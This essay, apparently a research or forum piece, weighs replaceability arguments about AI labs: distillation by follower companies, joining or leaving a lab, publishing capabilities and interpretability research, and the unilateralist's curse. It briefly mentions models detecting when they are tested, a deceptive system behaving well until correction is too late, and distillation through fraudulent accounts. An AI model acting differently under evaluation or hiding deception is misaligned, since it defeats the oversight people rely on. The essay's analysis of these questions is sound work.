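There is good evidence that followers depend on leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and examines how companies with so much less can stay close. They do so partly through their own ingenuity, since scarcity pushes them towards efficient methods, and partly by copying. Researchers change jobs and talk, and outsiders reconstruct methods from what a company publishes. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2,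 Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

Leading labs also show others what is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs built similar models within months, some using much less computing power. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved once someone showed it could be done.

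The most direct form of dependence is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account and used it to argue for restricting chip exports, but Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to Congress. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several, though probably not by a factor of ten.

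Followers don't depend entirely on leaders. The Chinese companies would presumably have built strong models without Claude, only later, and leading labs also learn from open research. But when a leading lab points to a rival four months behind, the lab's own work may be helping that rival keep up.

Withholding a model can slow followers as well as the leader, because nobody can distil a model they cannot query. Followers were 6 to 7 months behind in hacking in October 2026, compared with four months behind in general capability in May, as we would expect if restricting Mythos had slowed them. This is weak evidence, because the two figures come from different tests and hacking may be harder to learn.

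Delaying a release can also make a follower's lag look shorter than it is. These measurements start from a model's release. If a leader finishes a model in January and holds it until April, a follower that matches it in June appears to be two months behind when it is really five.

### What a refusal reveals

Cases of restraint are fairly informative about p and lead time, because anyone can observe whether a substitute appears after a company refuses, and how soon. They provide hardly any evidence about R, which depends on what would have happened if the company had gone ahead. For example, there is no record of how rivals would have reacted to a public Claude in the summer of 2022, or of what attackers would have done with an unrestricted Mythos.

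These cases suggest a pattern in p and lead time, though there are very few of them. When one determined buyer wanted a service that several companies could provide, as the Pentagon did in 2018 and 2026, it replaced whichever company refused and lost little time. Rivals needed months to catch up when a company had a model that nobody else could yet match.

The list probably makes substitution look more common than it is. When a rival signs a contract that another developer turned down, the press usually reports it. But if a lab quietly drops a dangerous project and nobody else takes it up, outsiders may never learn that the project existed.

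Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all kept building more capable models while they held back on a contract, a release or a training run. People who say that someone worse would take a lab's place are usually thinking of a lab that stops altogether, which no frontier lab has yet done.

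## Joining or leaving an AI lab

Suppose a frontier lab offers jobs to two people who both think advanced AI may kill everyone. One is an engineer who would do capabilities work, making the training of the lab's largest models more efficient. The other is a researcher who would study how to detect deception in those models. The recruiter tells each of them that the lab will hire someone else if they decline. This reassures the engineer because it reduces the harm she would do by accepting, but it should discourage the researcher because it also reduces the good he would do.

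### Whether the lab would fill the engineer's place

Say that the engineer would add 10 units of progress a year and that her substitute would be 90 percent as productive. If p is the chance that the lab hires the substitute when she declines, then by accepting she adds

10 − (p × 9)

units. That is about 1.5 at p = 0.95 and 7.3 at p = 0.3, so a great deal depends on how the lab hires.

Some employers have no fixed number of places. Kuhn's example in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* is Jane Street, a trading firm that he says hires as many qualified people as it can find, a policy he calls threshold hiring. Someone who accepts an offer there takes nobody else's job, and if she declines, the firm has one fewer employee. Kuhn suggests that technical talent may be so scarce that even much higher pay would not attract more of it, and that very profitable firms are under little pressure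 to hire efficiently. He adds that even if the policy is irrational, an applicant should go by what the firm actually does. At a lab that hired this way, p would be close to 0 and the engineer would add nearly all of her 10 units.

Christiano, replying under the post, asked how such a firm sets its threshold. A firm that hires anyone who will earn it more than they cost seems to insiders to have no quota. But as people enter an industry, each additional worker earns the firm less, so firms gradually raise the bar, and they lower it again as people leave. Christiano therefore expected the long-run effect of one applicant to be much closer to what supply and demand would predict. If p is between 0.2 and 0.8, Todd's rough range for ordinary markets, the engineer adds between 2.8 and 8.2 units.

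An economist might say I would be wrong to treat that range as settled for AI, because labs take time to adjust their hiring standards. If they need two years and the dangerous work happens in the next two years, Kuhn's simpler picture is the better guide.

There is little public evidence about which picture fits frontier labs. In the 2023 edition of its review of lab careers, 80,000 Hours said the jobs could be extremely competitive to get, but also that labs often lacked enough staff to write and carry out good internal policies. A lab can reject thousands of applicants and still hire everyone who meets its standard, so strong competition doesn't rule out threshold hiring. An applicant can ask the lab for a more useful figure, the number of people who met its standard but were turned away.

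The substitute may also be an AI model. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI already use AI to automate some of their model development, and that Claude has completed an AI research experiment with minimal human input. If a model can do most of the engineer's tasks, p may be high even when no other person is qualified. But if her job is to decide what many models work on, a slightly less able substitute could make much more than a 10 percent difference.

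### Where the runner-up goes

So far the sum covers only one lab. If the engineer accepts, the runner-up works somewhere else, and may do capabilities work there. Let e be the progress the runner-up would add in that other job. For the field as a whole, the engineer's acceptance adds

10 − p × (9 − e)

| What the runner-up does instead | Progress added at p = 0.95 | Progress added at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
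| Leaves capabilities work (e = 0) | 1.5 | 7.3 |
| Joins a smaller company and adds half as much (e = 4.5) | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| Adds just as much at a rival lab (e = 9) | 10 | 10 |

In the bottom row, the field gains a whole engineer however easily the lab could have replaced her, so p makes no difference. In a longer chain of displacements where every post is certain to be filled, the field gains the engineer and loses only the person who leaves capabilities work at the end, if anyone does. An engineer who defends her job by arguing that p = 0.95 is therefore assuming that someone along the chain leaves capabilities work.

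Her own alternative matters too. If she would otherwise join a rival lab and do the same work, declining achieves little. If she would otherwise do safety research at a charity, the charity loses a researcher if she accepts. Aaron Tucker, another commenter on Kuhn's post, pointed out that when firms are trying to hire and failing, charities are probably short of people too. A low p then counts against the job twice, because the lab gains someone it could not have found elsewhere and the charity loses someone it cannot replace.

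### A more careful person in the job

The engineer may reply that she would do the job more carefully than the runner-up. Suppose her care would prevent 2 units of harm that he would cause, and each unit of progress does one unit of harm. Then she would do 10 units of harm and he would do 11 (9 from progress and 2 from carelessness), so the break-even p is 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91. At p = 0.95 she reduces the expected harm by about half a unit. At p = 0.3 she increases it by 6.7 units, because the job would probably have stayed empty. If the runner-up joins a rival lab instead, her taking the job does not prevent the harm from his carelessness.

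80,000 Hours thinks that an employee who isn't very senior probably can't influence many specific decisions, but can help to form the "conscience" of an organisation, and can complain internally, blow the whistle or resign if something goes badly wrong. It also says that criticism is taken far more seriously when it comes from a high performer, so employees who want influence should spend almost all of their working time doing their jobs well. This is good advice for a safety researcher, but an engineer whose job is to speed up training would have to do a lot of harm before being listened to.

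Bargaining power raises a similar difficulty. *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that Anthropic is under strong pressure to appear to follow its employees' values because it wants to keep them, and that employees should use this to demand answers from its leaders. But an employee has this power only if the company would struggle to replace her. Her threat to leave is weak if p is 0.95 and strong if p is 0.3, but at 0.3 she also adds 7.3 units of progress a year until she leaves. She has to use the same value of p to estimate both her harm and her influence.

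Employees are harder to replace when they act together. Google could have replaced any one of the people who signed the petition against Project Maven, but not thousands of them at once. An engineer who is counting on collective influence should find out whether her future colleagues would ever act together.

### The safety researcher

For a safety researcher, the units measure benefit. Suppose his work is worth 10 units, the runner-up is 90 percent as good, and there is a 95 percent chance that the runner-up would fill the post if he declined it (p = 0.95). He then adds only about 1.5 units by taking the job, before counting what the runner-up does instead. If the runner-up does equally good safety research elsewhere, the field gains the full 10 units, and the researcher need not worry much about being replaceable. If the runner-up leaves safety research because there are no other jobs in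 it, the field gains very little from his taking the post.

People who strongly disapprove of a lab may still distinguish safety research there from capabilities work. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin argues that Anthropic's participation in the race makes it more likely that everyone dies, and dies sooner. He tells people not to do anything there that advances capabilities, but he has no strong view on safety research, saying only "Work on alignment at Anthropic if you must".

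A safety researcher who joins a lab should still account for some harm. His findings may make the models more useful and easier to sell. He also lends the lab his reputation. Critics of the labs argue that companies point to their safety research to look responsible, which helps them avoid stricter rules and recruit idealistic engineers. Some of this would happen without him, because another researcher of equal standing would give the lab much the same benefit. A well-known scientist whose arrival makes the news is harder to replace for his reputation than for his research, so he should count more of the harm as his own.

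How much good a researcher can do at a lab depends on how hard the safety problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the company's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate. If careful work with roughly the present methods can make advanced AI safe, Anthropic looks like a good place to do it. If those methods fall well short, Mowshowitz thinks the outlook is grim for everyone. A researcher who believes they do could still join to study the problem, but would need a different reason to help the company succeed.

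### What 80,000 Hours advised

In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours gave the overall recommendation "it's complicated". It guessed that slower progress in AI would be better and that broadly advancing capabilities was probably harmful, because it left less time to prepare. But it thought that many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm or might even help. One reason was the replaceability argument that faster progress by the existing labs might keep less cautious ones from entering the field. Another was that if research slows while the supply of computing power keeps growing, progress may come later but more suddenly.

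The charity advised people to avoid some jobs unless they felt very confident that the lab was a force for good. These jobs included work that makes training very large models more efficient through better model designs, training methods or hardware, which is the kind of work the engineer was offered. The charity thought jobs in marketing, fundraising and turning research into products were also fairly likely to be harmful, since they add to the hype. It was most enthusiastic about safety research, information security and policy work, whose main effect could be to reduce the risk.

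80,000 Hours had also asked 22 people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that advance AI capabilities. It chose people it considered well informed and knew to hold a range of views. Eleven replied, and they disagreed. Counting how many took each side would tell us little, because they were chosen partly for their differences and half of those asked didn't reply, but the replies do show that well-informed people can still disagree on this question.

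Some of the experts the charity consulted warned that anyone who joins a lab should assume that working there will affect how they think. A person may come to think safety matters less because colleagues think so, without hearing an argument they would accept. In 2023 the charity thought this was becoming less of a worry, because the labs were increasingly concerned about the risks. That is only partly reassuring, since an employee can go on believing that AI may kill everyone while changing her mind about what labs should do about it. For example, she may join believing that all the labs should stop, and later decide that her own should continue while the others stop.

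Readers objected to the review's premise as well as its details. One said it was close to asking whether to work at a leading oil company, or on the Manhattan Project after a physicist had calculated a 10 percent chance that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Someone replied on behalf of 80,000 Hours that a careful, leading AI project might greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, so it would be strange not to consider working there. That argument depends mostly on whether a careful lab can lead without causing other labs to speed up.

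### The dispute over the job board

80,000 Hours also lists vacancies at AI labs on its job board, which led a critic to complain to its staff. The board presented the jobs as hand-picked to help with the world's most pressing problems and described Anthropic as a safety and research company, with no warning about the harm the labs might do. Some of the vacancies were for product development and IT support. The critic argued that many people would click through to an application without reading the long review, and proposed linking to 80,000 Hours' advice on avoiding harm beside each lab job.

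80,000 Hours removed one of the vacancies, for a software engineer on a data team, because the role looked more focused on capabilities than when the charity first listed it. It kept most of the others. It replied that safety research at the labs was not harmful on balance, and that for some readers even a job outside safety could be the best next step.

Replaceability works differently for a job board than for one applicant, because a board reaches many people and can raise the quality of the whole shortlist. If labs hire everyone above a threshold, each qualified engineer the board sends is an additional hire. If they have a fixed number of posts, the board still helps them fill those posts with better engineers. It also makes each safety researcher easier to replace, which is good for safety research, though each researcher can then claim to have added less. These effects are reasons to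 judge safety and capabilities vacancies separately, as 80,000 Hours did to some extent. Either way, the case for a warning on the page itself seems strong, because a warning has little downside and, according to the review it would link to, some of these jobs may be very harmful.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, 27, had a job like the engineer's. He had spent three years on pretraining research, mostly at OpenAI. On 8 September 2026 he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Mills (2026), who interviewed him the next day, reports in *Scoop* that he had been there for four months, though other accounts give a shorter time.

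Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that can improve itself. He thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though Stanciuc notes that he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies deciding on their own to develop such systems. He told Mills that he finally quit because of the pressure on the companies and the growing difficulty of monitoring the models, which can now detect when someone is testing them.

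Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His complaint was about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." These remarks seem to conflict with the statement that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he thought that taking part in the race was itself irresponsible, as his posts suggest. Amodei later told an interviewer that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Coxon rejected that almost immediately.

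Coxon gave up money to leave. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest (become theirs to keep), and he left two months before that. He still held shares in OpenAI. Mills contrasts him with others who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested. Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it can't show that he was right.

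The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders responded that he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, though he was already drafting it, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan called on Congress to act. Amodei, who had published his own call to slow down the day before, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In that call, he ruled out halting the training of models, whereas Coxon had written that a temporary ban on improving their capabilities might be necessary.

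We can't tell from this whether his leaving delayed the training of any Anthropic model. If the company could find another pretraining researcher, it probably lost little, especially as he had only just arrived. Whatever his resignation achieved came mostly from what he said in public, and that depended on support from people who had stayed. Paddo argues that the posts spread so far because people still working at the labs confirmed them, including Hubinger and two other Anthropic researchers, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

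*Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) asks whether Coxon would have done more good by staying and raising his concerns internally. That objection is serious for a senior researcher, but weaker for Coxon, who was four months into a job in pretraining and would have had to keep improving the models while he waited for influence. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon did not say what anyone should do about the danger. Coxon did suggest a temporary ban, though the suggestion was thin.

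Goertzel (2026) makes a different criticism in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*: that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined either lab, and that an organised network helped him publicise his exit. If so, his resignation is weaker evidence that something he saw inside alarmed him. He would also be an example of someone whose fears survived three years of working at the labs, despite the warnings that workplaces change people's minds.

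### The OpenAI departures of 2024

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asks why Coxon's warning on leaving spread when so many earlier ones had not. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, the same week that Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, left. The two had led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to paddo, Leike's post reached about 6 million views, compared with 169 million for Coxon's.

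Leike accused his employer of a failing he had seen, whereas Coxon mostly predicted one. They also withdrew different kinds of work. Leike was a safety researcher and soon joined Anthropic, so OpenAI lost his research but the field kept it. His move helped if he could do more at Anthropic, but hurt if OpenAI needed him more and could not find anyone as good. Coxon worked on capabilities and left the industry, so the field lost his work, at least until someone replaced him.

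An earlier departure had much larger effects than either. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI and then, in 2021, started another frontier lab. Someone who resigns because of the race should count the effects of their next job when estimating what leaving will do.

### Before accepting, and afterwards

The engineer and the safety researcher can settle most of this before they sign, by answering a few questions in writing.

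1. What will I work on in the first year, and can I refuse a transfer to capabilities work?
2. If I decline, will the lab appoint someone already on the shortlist, keep looking, or leave the post empty? How many people met its standard last time and did not get an offer?
3. Where will the runner-up work if I accept?
4. What would I do instead, and could that employer find someone else?
5. Which decision in this job would I make differently from the runner-up, and would I have the authority to make it?
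6. What would the lab have to do, or stop doing, for me to leave?
7. Could I afford to leave? 80,000 Hours suggests having enough savings for at least six to twelve months.

Giving a copy of the answers to a friend outside the industry helps, because the friend won't have been through the same changes of mind. 80,000 Hours also advises people who are unusually sensitive to incentives and social pressure not to work at a lab, and the friend may be a better judge than the applicant of whether that description fits.

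After a few months, an employee will know things they could only guess as an applicant, such as how long vacancies on the team stay open and whether anyone acts on a junior colleague's objections. At a lab where the first shares vest after six months, someone with doubts in the fifth month has a reason to put off thinking about them. A review in the seventh month avoids that temptation. After that, a yearly review is reasonable, with an earlier one if the job moves towards capabilities work or the lab weakens a safety commitment that was a reason for joining.

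## Publishing work that advances AI capabilities

Researchers outside frontier labs can speed up the labs' work by publishing. Suppose a university researcher finds a way to train models with half the computing power. She thinks AI is already moving too fast, but other groups are working on the same problem, and one of them will probably find her method soon. She therefore reasons that publishing it would do little harm.

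Her premise also implies that waiting does little harm. If another group will publish the method in three months, publishing now gives the world three extra months of whatever harm and good it does. Having close rivals shrinks both by the same proportion, so it doesn't show which is larger. If she waits, she could lose the credit for being first, which matters to her career but hardly to anyone else. Some safety researchers start from the same premise and keep quiet, reasoning that if an idea is right and important, the people building advanced AI will find and publish it sooner or later, and then everyone can discuss it freely.

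### How long until someone else finds it

Let n be the number of other teams looking for the method, and r the chance that each of them finds it in a given month. If the teams work independently, the expected wait until one of them succeeds is about

1 ÷ (n × r) months

If four rival teams each have a 10 percent chance per month of making the same discovery, the expected wait is 2.5 months. With only one such team, it is 10 months. Ten teams with a 1 percent chance each also give 10 months, so counting rivals isn't enough. In ordinary science, two teams seldom make the same discovery at the same time, so a researcher who puts r at 10 percent a month should be able to name the teams and say how far along they are.

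A team that finds the method may also keep it private. If each of the four teams has an even chance of publishing what it finds, the average wait for a publication rises from 2.5 months to nearly six, and there is a 1 in 16 chance that none of them ever publishes. This longer wait is the relevant one if the danger is that anyone at all could use the method, but not if the danger is that a frontier lab will use it, because the lab can do so after discovering it privately.

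Publishing an idea early also speeds up later ideas that build on it. If the first comes out 2.5 months early, the second can too. If someone publishes four ideas, each building on the last, and each paper saves another 2.5 months, the fourth can come out ten months early, even though each paper looks harmless by itself.

### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and described how it worked, but released only the smallest of its four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the company released the other three in May, August and November, and used the nine months to study possible misuse with four outside research groups.

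According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, by August the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had made a full-size version public. Some other developers were also withholding models. For example, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington did not publicly release the large versions of GROVER, a similar model.

That same month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models before, released a full-size copy. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues justified the release partly on the grounds that "our replication efforts are not unique". They also argued that people need large models to detect text generated by such models.

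Others had copied GPT-2 but had not published their copies, so the existence of those copies was poor evidence that one of them would soon be released. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes how Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a copy in about a week. He had intended to publish it but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. According to his *Addendum*, he later found that it performed significantly worse than the original. The chance that someone would replicate GPT-2 within six months was close to 1, but the chance that someone would release a full-size copy in that time was much lower. OpenAI had also told everyone roughly what to do, so replicating an unpublished method would take longer than six months.

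The delay's effect is harder to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported in November that the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse. If the model was never very dangerous, the delay had little harm to prevent. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which was working on publication norms, called the staged release "a useful experiment". Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy could not work for long because motivated people could replicate the model anyway. By 2024, a model of that class cost about $20 to train, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

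To train the copy, the Brown students built a public collection of web text, because OpenAI had kept its own private. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were still downloading the collection almost 500,000 times a month.

### Christiano and training on human feedback

A more detailed dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an alignment technique that may also have sped up the whole field. Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended doing so in early 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

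Christiano did the work because he thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate what it does and train it on their evaluations. He expected the basic version to run into trouble eventually, because people can't always judge the consequences of an action and a deceptive system might behave well until it was too late to correct. But at the time, most researchers he talked to thought even the basic version was impractical, so few were interested in how it might fail. He wanted to get it working so that people could study its failures and try to fix them.

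Christiano thought that research on human feedback had done little harm by speeding up AI. He argued that safety researchers are a small share of the field, that training on good examples works nearly as well as human feedback, and that companies would have adopted human feedback once it became valuable to them. He also argued that slowing progress now means faster progress later, as companies catch up. He guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI most, though not the top ten, and that it had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

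Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thought the harm was far greater. He believed that human feedback was the main difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also doubted that anyone else would have done the work soon. Anthropic was the only other lab focused on capabilities that had built a system for training on human feedback, and much of its staff had come from OpenAI.

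Christiano answered that ChatGPT took off because it was free, easy to use and built for conversation, and because the public had not noticed how good models had become. He thought people would have noticed anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed human feedback or something equally good in his place. Habryka objected that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have declined if colleagues had argued that the method would speed up the industry. He thought the evidence would have been better if teams with no connection to Christiano had taken up the method on their own.

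Soon afterwards Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot that became notorious for its aggressive replies. It had apparently not been trained with human feedback, and Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that the alternatives to such training could not produce a viable product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since other models trained without human feedback did not have the same faults.

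Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared numbers. Habryka was counting all AI investment, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka credited human feedback with most of ChatGPT's success, which implies that human feedback brought advanced AI forward by more than four weeks. Christiano's estimate for human feedback was a few days.

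Another critic argued that if others would have developed the method anyway, Christiano's work was neutral on balance, and if they wouldn't have, it was harmful. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that people have to weigh the harm against the benefits before calling the work harmful. I think he is right, and also consistent, because he says the work brought forward both the harm and the good. His case then depends on what safety researchers did with their early start. He conceded that most of the follow-up research did not work well on models of GPT-3's size, so safety researchers could have let others develop human feedback and worked on something else in the meantime. He called this the most compelling argument that the work did not have much impact.

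### Publishing what models can do

In July 2023 Christiano also defended publishing tests of what models can do. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* argues for sharing the results and some details of the agents that testers build, which are models set up to carry out multi-step tasks. He argued that developers who underestimate a model will take too few precautions with it, and that governments respond mainly to dangerous abilities they know about. But publishing also attracts investment and shows researchers what to improve. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harms.

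He relied partly on the fact that people had independently found chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, several times within two months of GPT-3's release. But the idea did not spread widely then, because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique did not yet work very well. So even when people rediscover an idea within weeks, a prominent publication may speed up its adoption across the field by much more than that.

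Christiano also thought that improving agents now would slow progress later, because companies would already have made the easy improvements. He guessed that speeding up progress by a day now would slow it by half a day later. He valued a later day at about twice a day now, since researchers would have more dangerous systems to study and governments would be more alarmed. With those figures, the gain and the loss cancel out. But he found a later slowdown of anything from zero to 0.9 of a day plausible, which puts the net effect anywhere from losing a full day to gaining the equivalent of 0.8 of a day.

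In the discussion under *Thoughts on sharing information*, one reader thought the main question was what people would try anyway. Carefully testing a reckless agent is clearly useful if hobbyists are about to build a similar one, but if nobody would have tried, the testers may be giving people the idea. The reader also warned against every major lab building something because it expects the others to.

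Publishing test results also differs from publishing the methods used to get them. If a model can break into a corporate network, a government can act on that result without knowing how the testers got the model to do it, but a competitor would learn more from the method.

### Publishing interpretability research

Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside a model. Safety researchers hope to use this work to detect deception, but a better understanding of a model may also help people make it more capable.

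*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* gives the example of H3, a December 2022 paper that proposed an alternative to attention, the mechanism most language models use to relate the words in a text to one another. With attention, a text ten times as long takes about 100 times as much computation, but with the H3 design it takes only a little more than ten times as much. The H3 researchers credited an Anthropic study of induction heads, which are parts of a model that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text. A later design called Hyena drew on the same study.

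Readers disagreed about how worrying this was. One knew of no capability improvement inspired by interpretability that had lasted as models grew. Another pointed out that interpretability had produced just as few lasting improvements in alignment, and expected general insights to help capabilities researchers more, because those researchers are more numerous and have the easier task. This reader wanted interpretability researchers to focus on models' values, where any discovery would mostly help safety. A third thought barriers to publishing would do more harm than a few capability gains, because they would stop a large academic field from growing around interpretability.

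The claim that interpretability has not helped capabilities now looks too strong. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, credits close study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements" to models, though it counts looser kinds of analysis as interpretability. Replaceability is hard to judge in the case of the H3 design. Capabilities researchers often improve models by trial and error, so they might have reached the design without Anthropic's work on induction heads. But few teams were studying induction heads, so another team might have taken a long time to publish the same insight.

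Most of the field has chosen to publish. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets out a public research agenda and has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the safety organisation Apollo Research and several universities.

### Publication at frontier labs in 2026

Labs have become more guarded about capabilities research. In 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that the industry's culture of open publication might have to end, and Anthropic said it rarely published capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up the field. In 2026 the leading American labs announce what their models can do and publish a lot of safety research, but they keep most training details private. Developers of open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 also give away the finished model.

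Labs therefore mostly decide whether their employees' work is published. Their private research makes the rediscovery model harder for an outside researcher to use. The labs may already have her method, in which case publishing it would mainly help the developers behind them. She can't infer much from their silence, because a lab has commercial reasons to keep a method secret whether or not it thinks the method is dangerous.

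### When the most optimistic researcher decides

If several people can each publish something, it comes out as soon as one of them thinks it should. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that too much gets published as a result, even when everyone involved is unselfish and unbiased.

In their model, each person estimates the value of publishing with some random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so publishing would do harm, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking that publishing would do good. With N people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is

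1 − (1 − 0.16)^N

which is about 50 percent for four people, 82 percent for ten and 97 percent for twenty.

The belief that someone will publish anyway makes this worse. Suppose ten researchers have the method, and one who thinks it is harmful calculates a 79 percent chance that at least one of the other nine will publish it. If she decides she may as well publish it herself, the chance of publication rises to 100 percent. If all ten reason this way, they will publish the method even if they all think it is harmful.

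In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He correctly assumed that others were doing similar experiments, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

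One remedy is for each researcher to require a higher estimated value before publishing. Her decision to publish matters only if nobody else publishes, so she should consider what it would imply if everyone else had examined the method and decided against publishing it. In a version of the model where publishing is equally likely to be good or bad, each person should publish only if they estimate its value at 0.54 or more when two people could publish, and at about 1 or more when four could.

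*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* develops this reasoning. If everyone took the others' silence as proof of harm, nobody would ever publish, and silence would then prove nothing. The solution is for each person who favours publishing to do so only some of the time. Suppose there are 15 people whose impressions are each right 75 percent of the time, and publishing a harmful paper is as bad as withholding a beneficial one. Each person who favours publishing should then do so with a probability of about 15 percent. A harmful paper would come out about 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if everyone followed their own impression and less than 2 percent if the 15 could vote and abide by the majority.

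People who can't vote on a decision can still defer to a rule or an institution. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that a researcher keeps her own opinion but lets the group decide. They cite a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for dangerous information after two published studies raised fears about biological weapons.

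*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. Bostrom and colleagues accept this, and acknowledge in their 2013 version that their principle could have required Galileo to obey the Church. But their model assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good, which is a poor description of an authority protecting its own position. Withholding a method by mistake is also easier to correct than publishing it by mistake, because anyone who withheld it can publish it later, but nobody can recall a paper that others have read.

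### Publish, delay, share privately or withhold

A researcher can consider four options in order, moving to the next only if the last one looks too harmful.

Publishing is justified without a replaceability argument when the good would outweigh the harm even if nobody else would find the result for years. Many tests of what models can do meet this standard, but a cheaper training method doesn't for someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast. It may be possible to publish the results and leave out the method.

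Delaying publication makes sense if somebody could use the extra time. It helps to write down who will do what during the delay and to set a date for reconsidering the decision. If another group publishes first, there is usually little reason to keep waiting. A dated, confidential copy held by a third party would protect some of the researchers' credit, much as the Protein Data Bank does for structural biologists.

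**Sharing privately** makes sense if a small group could do most of the good. OpenAI gave its research partners access to the larger GPT-2 models under legal agreements, and some interpretability researchers have proposed a network of people from different organisations who promise not to use one another's findings to advance capabilities. But each recipient is another person who could publish. If ten people receive a harmful method and each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, at least one of them will probably publish it, so they should agree beforehand on who decides whether to publish.

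**Withholding** a result makes sense if it would do serious harm even years from now, few others are close to finding it, and no small group could make good use of it. Withholding also requires good security. Stability AI planned to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages, but the model's weights leaked 12 days after the company first gave people access, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A researcher who expects from the start to have to keep her results secret should probably choose a different project.

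## Withholding criticism to keep influence

People in and around the labs hold back criticism as well as research. They expect to do more good with their influence than with a public complaint, and they fear that someone less careful would gain any influence they lost. An insider says nothing for fear that someone more pliable would replace them. An outside adviser or tester says nothing for fear that the lab would stop sharing information and consult someone less critical. A critic with no access to lose spares the most careful lab, believing that an attack on it would help worse ones.

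Each of them is relying on three claims: that silence buys influence, that somebody uses the influence, and that speaking would forfeit it.

| Who stays quiet | Silence buys influence if | The influence gets used if | Speaking forfeits it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Managers listen to discreet staff more than to known critics | She objects in private when a decision matters | The lab would fire or sideline her, and her successor would object less |
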